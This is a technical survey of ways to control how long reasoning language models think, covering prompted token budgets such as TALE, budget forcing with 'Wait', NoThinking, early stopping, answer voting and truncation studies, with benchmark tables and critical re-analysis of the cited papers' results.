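# Limiting how long reasoning models think: budget forcing, token budgets, NoThinking and early exit

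## Token budgets written into the prompt, 2024

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out extended working before they answer. The working is often many times longer than the answer, which makes responses slower and more expensive. Since 2024 researchers have looked for ways to control the length of the working while the model runs, without retraining it. The simplest is to ask for brevity in the prompt. Later methods cut the working off, prolong it, skip it, or stop it once the answer seems to have settled. With all of these methods, it is hard to know beforehand which questions need the working.

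### Tokens, thinking blocks and limits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. It writes them one at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next step. The probability of a whole output *o* of *l* tokens, given a question *q*, is therefore a product:

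p(o | q) = p(o₁ | q) × p(o₂ | q, o₁) × … × p(o_l | q, o₁, …, o_{l−1})

*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how a reasoning model samples its working token by token until it produces a special end-of-thinking marker, then samples a final answer that depends on both the question and the working. The text before the marker is the thinking block, and its length is not fixed in advance. The point at which the model produces the marker unaided is its natural stop.

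Each thinking token takes another step of computation, so the user waits longer when a model thinks longer. OpenAI also charges for these tokens as output, though it does not show them to the user. According to its developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens, depending on the problem. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are thinking.

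A prompted budget is a request in the prompt to use no more than a stated number of tokens. With a hard cap, a program outside the model counts the thinking tokens and closes the thinking block at the limit. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a version in which the program sets the score of every token except the end-of-thinking marker to minus infinity. The model can then produce only that marker, and it has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far.

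A limit on total output is cruder, because the model can reach it before starting its answer. OpenAI warns developers that they may pay for a response with no visible text. Verma (2026) reports an example in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on openly available models. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, used its entire 256-token output limit on thinking, wrote no answer, and scored 8.4%.

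Four benchmarks recur in this research:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems in arithmetic, with 1,319 questions in its test set.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field scored 69.7%, according to Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*.

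### TALE: letting the model guess its own budget

In 2024, the usual way to get an ordinary language model to show its reasoning was chain-of-thought prompting, which adds a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that much of the resulting text was redundant. They suspected this was partly because human raters prefer detailed responses, which teaches models to be wordy. To shorten the reasoning, they added a token budget to the instruction, as in "Let's think step by step and use less than 50 tokens".

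Choosing the token budget is the hard part, and the TALE method leaves it to the model. In the first call, the model reads the question and estimates the minimum number of tokens needed for a complete and accurate response. A program copies the estimate into the step-by-step instruction, and the model answers under that budget in a second call.

In one of the paper's examples, a ship sails out from 1 to 4 pm at 50 miles per hour and returns at 30, and the model must work out how long the return takes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrongly replied "3 hours" when it answered directly. With the ordinary step-by-step instruction, it wrote 271 tokens and reached the right answer, five hours. Under TALE, it estimated a budget of 26 tokens and then wrote 68. The budget shortened the output, but even in an example chosen to illustrate the method, the model used more than twice the tokens it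 was allotted.

### Searching for the smallest workable budget

To judge such guesses, Han and colleagues searched for the best budget for each question. They start from the number of tokens the model writes with no budget, say 258, then prompt it to use half as many, 129, and check the answer. If the answer is still right, they halve the budget again, and they continue until a check fails. The paper calls this a binary search, but the lower bound stays at zero, so the procedure never tries values between the last success and the first failure and finds the smallest workable budget only roughly.

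The search assumes that correctness on each question is monotonic in the budget. If the model gets a question wrong at one budget, it should get it wrong at every smaller budget, and if it gets the question right, it should also get it right at every larger one. This held for 90.91% of questions in a random sample from GSM8K, which is enough for a rough search. On GSM8K-Zero, a variant whose questions already contain their answers, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 70.32% when it answered directly and 65.04% when it worked step by step, so for some questions more working turned a right answer wrong. Han and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, or reasoning past the point where it helps.

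The search also showed that tightening a budget too far can lengthen the answer. On a question asking for the total hours of a week's after-work activities, GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 when asked to use fewer than 50, and 157 when asked to use fewer than 10. It gave the correct total, 17 hours, each time. Han and colleagues named this rebound "token elasticity". They attribute it to the model disregarding a constraint it cannot meet and reverting to longer reasoning. The token counts fit that explanation but cannot establish the cause on their own.

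The rebound looks weaker in the same paper's averages than in the example. With a budget equal to the model's unrestricted length, outputs averaged 654 tokens. At a quarter of that budget they averaged 245, at a sixteenth 222 and at a thirty-second 223. Accuracy stayed at about 76% down to a sixteenth. The cut to a thirty-second lowered it by almost seven points, to 69%, without shortening the outputs. *From Long to Lean* (2025) later gave elasticity as its reason for compressing a model's reasoning over several rounds instead of all at once.

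Because of the rebound, the smallest budget that keeps the answer right need not be the cheapest. Han and colleagues therefore added a second condition to the search: each new budget must also lead to fewer tokens than the one before. If T(x, β) is the number of tokens the model actually writes for question *x* under budget β, and *y* is the correct answer, the target is

β* = argmin T(x, β), over budgets β for which the model answers y.

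The search requires knowing *y*, so nobody can run it on a question whose answer they don't know. It is useful as a standard of comparison and as a source of training data.

The model's own budget estimates are only moderately accurate. Han and colleagues defined an ideal range for each question as the one-third of workable budgets with the lowest actual token use. Of the estimates, 60.61% fell inside this range, which the paper overstates as more than two-thirds. The rest missed by 110 tokens on average, a wide margin when a typical TALE answer is about 150 tokens long. The estimates also seem to be too low. In one test, doubling all of them raised accuracy from 67.33% to 72.66%, while output grew from 211 tokens to 280.

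### What TALE saved, and where it cost accuracy

The main test ran GPT-4o-mini on six sets of mathematics questions, four of them from MathBench, a collection graded by school level.

| Question set | Accuracy, no budget | Accuracy, TALE | Tokens, no budget | Tokens, TALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.35% | 84.46% | 318 | 77 |
| GSM8K-Zero | 99.50% | 98.72% | 253 | 23 |
| MathBench, arithmetic | 75.00% | 73.67% | 314 | 40 |
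| MathBench, middle school | 84.67% | 79.33% | 554 | 238 |
| MathBench, high school | 84.00% | 80.00% | 653 | 255 |
| MathBench, college | 78.00% | 70.00% | 676 | 260 |
| Average | 83.75% | 81.03% | 461 | 149 |

On average, TALE removed about two-thirds of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. (These averages are calculated from the table's rows; the paper's caption gives slightly different ones.) The average hides larger losses on the harder sets because half of the sets are easy. Accuracy rose on GSM8K but fell by 5.3, 4 and 8 points on the three school and college sets. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's size partly explains the drop on college mathematics. The larger GPT-4o lost less there, but its accuracy still fell from 84% to 80%.

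The extra call mattered little. Spending fell by 59%, somewhat less than the token count did, because users pay for input as well as output. On GSM8K-Zero, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 2.3 seconds per question with TALE, including the estimate, compared with 10.2 seconds without it. Results outside mathematics were weaker. Han and colleagues tried three writing and coding tasks and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. Scores fell on all three tasks, including from 0.20 to 0.07 on code summarization, though Han and colleagues call them comparable or better.

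The paper also describes a variant that fine-tunes a model on the short correct answers that the search found, so that it writes briefly without a budget in the prompt. This requires retraining, unlike the prompt-based method.

Almost all of these tests used ordinary models, which write out their working when a prompt tells them to. The exception was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. On college mathematics it scored 97.33% with 1,164 tokens under the step-by-step instruction, 96.66% with 678 tokens under TALE, and 96.00% with 602 tokens when the prompt asked for a direct answer. GPT-4o wrote only 5 tokens when asked for a direct answer. Evidently o3-mini still reasoned before answering, as its training would lead one to expect, and the step-by-step instruction only made that reasoning longer.

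The fair baseline for a reasoning model is therefore the plain question. Compared with that baseline, TALE used 76 more tokens and an extra call, and it scored two-thirds of a percentage point higher. Every score in this comparison is a multiple of 1/150, so the gain is probably one more correct answer.

### Do reasoning models keep to a stated budget?

Nearly two years after TALE, Verma asked two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, to keep their thinking on GSM8K problems under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, and repeated each condition with five random seeds.

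| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B overshot a 256-token budget by 69% and exceeded it on 82.5% of the problems. With a 1,024-token budget, it stopped 28% short on average. For both models, accuracy differed between budgets by no more than the noise between seeds. Verma interprets this as each model settling toward a length that the problem determines, and concludes that raising the budget didn't improve accuracy and lowering it didn't reduce cost.

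The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Qwen3-8B used 41% fewer tokens when asked for 256 than when asked for 1,024, with no loss of accuracy. Lowering the requested budget therefore did reduce token use, though by less than the requested three-quarters. The accuracy result may not carry over to AIME, because these models already solve nine in ten of GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic problems, which leaves little room for longer thinking to help.

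Models follow a token budget in the prompt only loosely because the number is just more text to condition on. It shifts the probabilities of later tokens, including the end-of-thinking marker, but nothing counts the tokens and stops the thinking when the budget is reached. The model would have to keep count itself, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that theirs could not do so reliably even after training for it. *BudgetThinker* (2025) tries to make up for this by training models on special tokens, inserted at intervals, that mark how much of the budget remains. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that in code generation, too, prompts influence the length of thinking but don't reliably enforce a limit.

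Commercial budgets often come with the same caveat. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide to a setting that gives the company's Claude models a thinking budget, calls the figure a target rather than a strict cap. The setting writes the figure into the prompt. Newer Claude models do not accept a thinking budget and take a general effort level instead. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a 2026 feature for long jobs that shows the model a running countdown, which it calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Too small a budget can backfire here too, though in a different way from TALE, because Claude may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early. Anthropic directs developers who need a firm ceiling to a separate limit on total output, which the server enforces. Verma similarly advises capping the tokens during generation or forcing the thinking block to end.

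## Budget forcing: cutting thinking off or prolonging it, from January 2025

In January 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues published budget forcing, a method that enforces a token limit instead of asking the model to keep to one. It can lengthen thinking as well as shorten it. To shorten it, a program inserts the end-of-thinking marker at a hard cap, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker when the model would normally stop and usually appends the word "Wait", so the model continues thinking.

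In one of the paper's examples, the model had to count the r's in "raspberry". It went through the word letter by letter, skipped one of the two adjacent r's, counted two and was about to stop. After the program added "Wait", the model reread the question, spelled the word out again and found three.

Budget forcing needs no training, but Muennighoff and colleagues did train the reasoning model they tested it on, s1-32B. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, on 1,000 hard questions with working and answers from a Google reasoning model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

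### Control, scaling and performance

The s1 team compared ways of setting how long a model thinks by running each method on AIME 2024 several times with different limits. Each run gave an average number of thinking tokens, *a*, and an accuracy, *f(a)*. The team then calculated three measures over the set of runs, *A*.

Control is the share of runs in which the thinking stayed within the limits set for that run. The bracket below equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not, and usually only the upper limit applies:

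Control = (1 / |A|) × Σ [a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max]

Scaling is the average slope between all pairs of runs. It is positive if accuracy tends to rise with more thinking:

Scaling = average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a), over all pairs with b > a

Performance is the best accuracy in any run:

Performance = max f(a)

| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% | 5 |
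| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Token limit in the prompt, plus a hard cap | 100% | 13 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% | 5 |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length | 50% | 25 | 36.7% | 2 |
| Sampling until a run fits the limit | 100% | −35 | 40.0% | 5 |

Budget forcing scores 100% for control because a program enforces the limit. The 40% score for prompted limits overstates how well the model follows them. For this test, the team trained a version of the model on examples labelled with token limits, yet its thinking averaged between 7,108 and 8,263 tokens whether the prompt allowed 1,024 tokens or 16,384. The two runs that counted as controlled had limits of 8,192 and 16,384, which the model's usual length happened not to exceed.

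The slopes deserve less weight. The ones that can be recalculated from the paper's run data match the published values only if they are measured in percentage points per doubling of thinking tokens, although the formula divides by the number of tokens. The −24 also depends on a single pair of runs that differ by 50 tokens in average length and one question in accuracy. Without that pair, the slope would be about +10. The highest slope in the table, 25, comes from only two runs, and both scored well below the 50.0% that s1-32B reached with no instruction about length.

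In the same data, when the prompt set a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model thought for 7,158 and scored 30.0%. When a program cut the thinking off at 2,048 tokens, it still scored 30.0%. At 1,024 tokens, however, the cutoff lowered accuracy from 26.7% to 3.3%.

### How much "Wait" added

s1-32B scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 when it stopped thinking on its own. Its score rose to 53.3% when the program blocked the stop twice, adding "Wait" each time, and to 56.7% when the program did this four times. By six times, the score had levelled off. Blocking the stop too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

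The whole gain is two questions out of 30, which is hard to distinguish from variation between runs. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that scores can shift noticeably even with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it.

The evidence that "Wait" itself helps is even weaker. With two forced continuations, AIME accuracy stayed at 50.0% when the program added nothing, "Hmm" or "Alternatively", and adding "Wait" gained only one question. On GPQA Diamond, all three words raised accuracy from 57.6% at the natural stop to 59.6%. On MATH-500, none of them improved on the 93.0% reached at the natural stop, and adding nothing lowered the score to 90.2%.

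A week later the team released s1.1, which they trained on the same 1,000 questions but with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without forcing, s1.1 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025. Adding "Wait" once or twice changed neither score, though it raised the GPQA Diamond score from 60.6% to 63.6%. The original s1, a weaker model, had improved from 26.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 with four added "Wait"s.

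### Choosing short answers is not the same as cutting them

The last row of the table describes rejection sampling. The program lets each run proceed without intervening, discards any that exceeds the limit and tries again until one fits. At the tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 tries per question. With rejection sampling, accuracy fell as the limit rose, whereas with budget forcing it rose on the same model and questions.

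Muennighoff and colleagues looked at one problem, about segments of length one whose ends lie on two axes. In a run with 3,981 thinking tokens, the model identified the right curve early and solved the problem. In another with 5,923, it settled on the wrong curve, backtracked repeatedly and gave a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that short runs tend to be those on the right track from the start, and that long ones are often long because something went wrong.

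*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in a larger comparison, which sampled 20 answers per question from each of four reasoning models. Averaged over three mathematics contests, the answer with the shortest thinking was right more often than a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The answer with the longest thinking was right less often than a random one by 12 to 19 points. These figures exclude runs that never finished thinking. One exception was QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, which scored 66.7% with its shortest answers and 72.3% with random ones. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also found that picking the shortest answer usually, but not always, beat taking a single sample.

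Length seems to be more a symptom of faulty reasoning here than a cause of it. Hassid and colleagues found that correct chains contained fewer words that signal backtracking, such as "but" and "however". One model averaged 95 of these words in correct chains and 352 in incorrect ones. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that the share of failed steps in a chain predicted correctness better than its length did. The pattern also reverses across questions, since models needed up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third as on the easiest.

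None of this shows that cutting a given chain short would help. Suppose that half of a model's runs on a question start well and finish after 3,000 tokens with the right answer. The other half start badly, backtrack, finish after 9,000 tokens and are right 40% of the time. Without a cap, the model scores 70%. Choosing a short run gives 100%. A cap at 3,000 tokens makes the runs that started badly answer before they have recovered. If 10% of them are right by then, accuracy falls to 55%.

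The method that Hassid and colleagues built on their finding avoids this problem because it never forces an answer from an unfinished chain. It starts several chains at once, stops them all when the first one or three have finished thinking, and takes a vote among the finished ones.

### Do caps explain the rising curve?

The s1 paper plots accuracy against thinking tokens and shows accuracy rising as thinking gets longer. Wu (2025) argued in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that caps on thinking length account for most of this rise. A lower cap forces the model to answer more questions prematurely, which reduces its accuracy below what it would have reached without a cap. Much of the rise is therefore accuracy recovering as the cap is loosened. Only results from extending thinking past the model's natural stopping point can show whether more thinking makes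 the model better than it already was.

Wu tested s1 and three other models on AIME 2024 under progressively lower caps. Accuracy rose with the cap for all four, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary model from which s1-32B was made. The rising curve is therefore not unique to models trained in long reasoning.

The ordinary Qwen models began to lose correct answers once the cap was about 100 tokens below the length they had originally needed, whereas s1 could still answer some questions correctly when its output was cut to a third of its original length. Wu attributes this difference to redundancy, because models that write long working often reach the answer early and then check it or solve the problem a second way. That would also explain why a cap of 2,048 tokens did not reduce accuracy in the s1 data while one of 1,024 reduced it severely.

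The study is small, with 30 questions, and only s1 had its thinking block closed at the cap. The other models kept reasoning after a hint to stop, so Wu gave them a different system prompt that told them to answer directly without reasoning. That changes the task as well as the length. A fifth model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, kept reasoning even then, so Wu left it out of this test. These weaknesses don't undermine the general point about the curve, which follows from how caps work, but the finding about a third of the output rests on one model and a handful of problems.

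Forcing an answer looks much better when the model would otherwise give none. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small recent reasoning model, about 4,000 tokens per question. Nearly every response on AIME and GPQA Diamond reached the limit unfinished. Closing the thinking block and allowing a short answer raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME and by 56.2 on GPQA Diamond. The model had evidently worked out many of the science answers but not yet written them down.

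### Repetition and changes of mind

Wu also examined s1's answers after adding up to seven "Wait"s past the point where the model would have stopped. Accuracy fluctuated after the fourth. Individual answers changed even when the total number correct did not. Of two problems, the model solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two. In a simpler illustration, a model first called 9.11 larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after the next. Someone who does not know the right answer cannot tell when to stop adding "Wait".

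More often nothing changed. Wu added "Wait" twice for four other models and averaged the results over two or three runs:

| Model | Accuracy at first | After two "Wait"s | Answer unchanged by the second "Wait" | Whole response repeated word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 15.6% | 87.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.9% | 82.0% | 1.1% |
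| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 55.6% |

The responses often opened with a phrase like "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the previous solution. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, reduced verbatim repetition but lowered accuracy for most models. However, these four models had already given a complete response before "Wait" was added, so the test was more like asking them to review their answer than preventing them from ending a thinking block.

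*Oops, Wait* (2026) offers a likely reason for the repetition. It locates the point in the reasoning where the probability of the answer jumps. A "wait" before that point usually extends or revises the reasoning, while a "wait" after it usually introduces a double-check or a restatement. Models have often settled on an answer by the time they would naturally stop, so a forced "Wait" would mostly be of the second kind. The word is also already common in these models' reasoning. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models that were trained on reasoning traces and whose base models lacked the word, and 13 of them used it, typically three or four times per 1,000 tokens.

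If that is right, "Wait" should help most when a model stops too early. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes such a case, in which two models' reasoning on olympiad questions was shorter when a long input came before the problem. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the shortened reasoning improved both models' accuracy, and the improvement was larger when the long input was removed.

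But early stopping can be harder to undo. After Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, it rarely thought for much longer than that, even when it had room for 64,000. Adding up to four "Wait"s under the larger limit did not improve its score on AIME, but raised it by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They conclude that the training had compressed the reasoning itself, not just taught the model to stop sooner.

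### Accuracy that rises and then falls

A two-question gain on AIME is weak evidence, but a larger test found that accuracy clearly improved past the natural stop and then fell steeply. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the smallest model used an average of 385 thinking tokens at its natural stop and scored 82.2%. Its score rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The initial gain is more than 60 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

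One GSM8K problem in the paper is about a man who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. When the model stopped thinking on its own, it correctly gave his profit as $70,000. It gave the same answer when its thinking was prolonged to about 5,000 tokens, but at 12,000 it answered that he had lost $10,000.

The point at which more thinking stops helping seems to depend on how hard the question is. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) used budget forcing both to cut thinking off and to prolong it, and found that accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens on easy problems but kept improving up to about 8,000 on the hardest. Beyond 12,000 tokens, further thinking lowered accuracy on average.

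Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion. In their account, extra thinking does not improve the reasoning; it spreads the model's answers more widely, and some of them happen to land on the right one. To show how this could work, they treat an answer as a point on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ_a², and the reward for an answer is another bell curve with variance σ_r². If the centres of the two curves are a distance *d* apart, the expected reward is

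E = 1 / √(2π(σ_r² + σ_a²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σ_r² + σ_a²)))

As the answers spread out, the first factor shrinks, because fewer of them fall in any one place. The second factor grows, because more of them reach a distant peak. Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum where the two variances add up to d², which means that the best answer variance is d² − σ_r². With the answers centred 2 units from the reward peak and a reward variance of 1, it is 4 − 1 = 3:

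| Answer variance | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.106 |
| 24 | 0.074 |

The expected reward more than doubles and then declines, even though the centre of the answers never moves closer to the peak. If the answers start within one standard deviation of the peak (d² ≤ σ_r²), any additional spread lowers the reward.

The model shows that scores can rise and then fall without better reasoning, but not that this is what happened, because it assumes the disputed point that thinking changes only the spread of the answers and never their centre. It also gives partial credit for near misses, whereas a mathematics benchmark gives none. It fits the GSM8K result poorly too, because the 1.5-billion-parameter language model already answered 82% of the questions correctly, so random changes to its answers should have spoiled more correct answers than they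 created. The five-point gain suggests that some of the early rechecking found real mistakes.

To test the idea, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. For the smallest model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%, below the 83.2% at the natural stop. Entropy also rose for the two larger models. So prolonged thinking makes a model's final answers less consistent. But these samples all continue from the same thinking, so they measure how much answers vary at the end of one chain, not across fresh attempts. Entropy would also rise if the model were abandoning correct answers, and the measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations.

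The practical comparison is better supported than the theory. Ghosal and colleagues tested two ways of using about 16,000 tokens per question. On GSM8K, adding "Wait" to a single chain left the smallest model 11.8 points below its score when it stopped on its own. Running about 40 independent chains of ordinary length (385 tokens each) and taking the most common answer put it 10.1 points above that score. Voting matched or improved on the natural-stop score for all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

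Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that lengthening one chain works better than voting over many. But they compared longer chains from s1-32B with votes over up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the longer chains also benefited from s1-32B's fine-tuning.

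## NoThinking: skipping the thinking block, from spring 2025

Voting over many ordinary chains can work better than prolonging one, but every chain still begins with a full thinking block. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, April 2025) tested what happens when a reasoning model skips that block. Its method, NoThinking, requires no training. A program opens the thinking block, writes "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." inside it, closes it, and lets the model continue.

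NoThinking removes the search that a model normally does in its thinking block, where it tries approaches, backtracks and checks. It keeps the written solution that normally follows, with its steps and final answer. The name is a little misleading, because the model still works through the problem step by step. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) includes a much stricter setting, in which the program starts the response with "The answer is" and the model completes it.

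### Results with and without a cap

Ma and colleagues scored both modes with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model gives *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen answers are wrong. With 10 samples, 3 of them right, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A user gets the benefit of pass@5 only if something can pick out the right answer from the five.

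The main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Four of the seven benchmarks were sets of math problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the somewhat easier contest AMC 2023, and the math part of OlympiadBench. The others were LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, and MiniF2F and ProofNet, which require proofs of theorems in a formal language that a computer can check.

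With no cap on length, NoThinking matched ordinary thinking on both theorem sets at every *k*, using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. Ma and colleagues do not settle on a reason but point out that the theorems are not easy, since OpenAI's o1 solved only 30% of MiniF2F. On the other five benchmarks, NoThinking was less accurate at pass@1 and caught up as *k* grew. Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model with the same architecture, also caught up on AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, so the effect is not unique to reasoning models.

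The researchers then used budget forcing to give both modes similar token budgets. At 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking scored higher at pass@1, but NoThinking scored higher from *k* = 2 upwards. LiveCodeBench was an exception, where thinking scored higher at pass@1 even on small budgets. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because skipping the thinking block did not shorten the output much there.

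### Choosing among parallel answers

Short answers take little compute to sample in parallel, and for the theorem sets, the Lean proof checker can identify which ones are valid proofs. Pass@k is therefore the accuracy a user would get. With parallel sampling and Lean, NoThinking matched the accuracy of a single full-length thinking run at one seventh of the latency and with a quarter of the total tokens.

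Most questions have no such checker, so for these Ma and colleagues scored each response by the model's confidence, measured by how far its next-token probabilities are from uniform. They ranked the *N* responses from most to least confident, gave the response at rank *r* a weight of √(N − r + 1), and chose the answer with the highest total weight. With four responses, the weights are 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1. If the most confident response says 12, the next two say 15 and the last says 20, then 15 wins with a total of about 3.1, against 2 for 12 and 1 for 20.

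| Contest and token cap | pass@k, thinking | pass@k, NoThinking | After voting, thinking | After voting, NoThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% |

Voting removed much of NoThinking's pass@k advantage. On AIME 2025, its lead shrank from almost 14 points to 3.3, which is one question. Choosing the single most confident response worked even less well than voting. With that method, NoThinking scored 20.0% on AIME 2024, against 40.0% for thinking. Voting doesn't work for LiveCodeBench because programs rarely match exactly, so the researchers had to use the most confident response there.

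In the paper's most striking comparison, on OlympiadBench, NoThinking with confidence voting scored 55.79%, while thinking without a cap scored 54.1% at nine times the latency. The paper measures latency as the maximum number of tokens generated, averaged over the samples and the questions, which leaves out the extra compute needed to run the samples in parallel. It samples up to 16 responses per question, and 16 responses at a ninth of the length would add up to about 1.8 times as many tokens as the one long response. NoThinking also had the advantage of a vote, while thinking had a single attempt.

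### A search cut off before it finishes

Wu's point about caps also applies to Ma and colleagues' low-budget results. A 700-token budget may fit a complete written solution, but only the start of a typical thinking block. The result is useful to anyone limited to 700 tokens, but it provides little evidence of whether thinking is worthwhile when there is room for it.

A newer test shows that much of the gap comes from truncation. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B on all of GSM8K with thinking on and off, under the same caps on total output. At 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on, and 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the cap. At 512 tokens the scores were 93.1% and 56.9%. Thinking caught up only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where responses averaged 744 tokens with thinking on and 153 with it off.

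Nie and colleagues split the 512-token score by whether the response had finished. The 37.4% that finished were right 99.0% of the time, and the rest 31.8% of the time:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The formula is simple bookkeeping, and the finished responses probably include most of the easier questions, but it does show that the loss is in the unfinished responses. The gap is also wider than it would be with budget forcing, because the model wasn't prompted for an answer at the cap and a program only searched the truncated text for one.

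The larger Qwen3.5-27B did worse under the same cap because it thinks for longer. At 512 tokens, it finished only 0.7% of its thinking responses and scored 18.4%, compared with 95.5% with thinking off.

Unfinished reasoning can still be useful. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues had the model first try each question without thinking, then think about the ones it had not finished. They passed any truncated reasoning to a separate answering step. With a thinking cap of 4,096 tokens, this method scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary thinking at the same cap and 68.4% for no thinking at 2,048.

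### What skipping costs when there is room to think

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, removed the truncation problem by allowing 16,000 tokens, and simplified NoThinking by leaving the block empty. They sampled 16 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for each problem in MATH-500, which has five levels of difficulty. Skipping the block was about as accurate as thinking on Levels 1 to 3, and slightly more accurate on Level 1. Thinking clearly improved accuracy only on the harder problems.

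Which problems are easy depends on the model, however. In the same paper, the 1.5-billion-parameter version without thinking lost 15.4 points on AIME 2024, 13.4 on MATH-500 and 9.2 even on GSM8K, which tests grade-school arithmetic.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, report similar losses for a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers:

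| Benchmark | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, NoThinking | Tokens, thinking | Tokens, NoThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.6% | 86.7% | 1,732 | 260 |
| MATH-500 | 94.6% | 82.8% | 4,071 | 729 |
| AMC 2023 | 83.4% | 60.2% | 7,530 | 1,268 |
| OlympiadBench | 59.3% | 39.3% | 8,606 | 1,536 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.0% | 27.7% | 12,328 | 3,546 |

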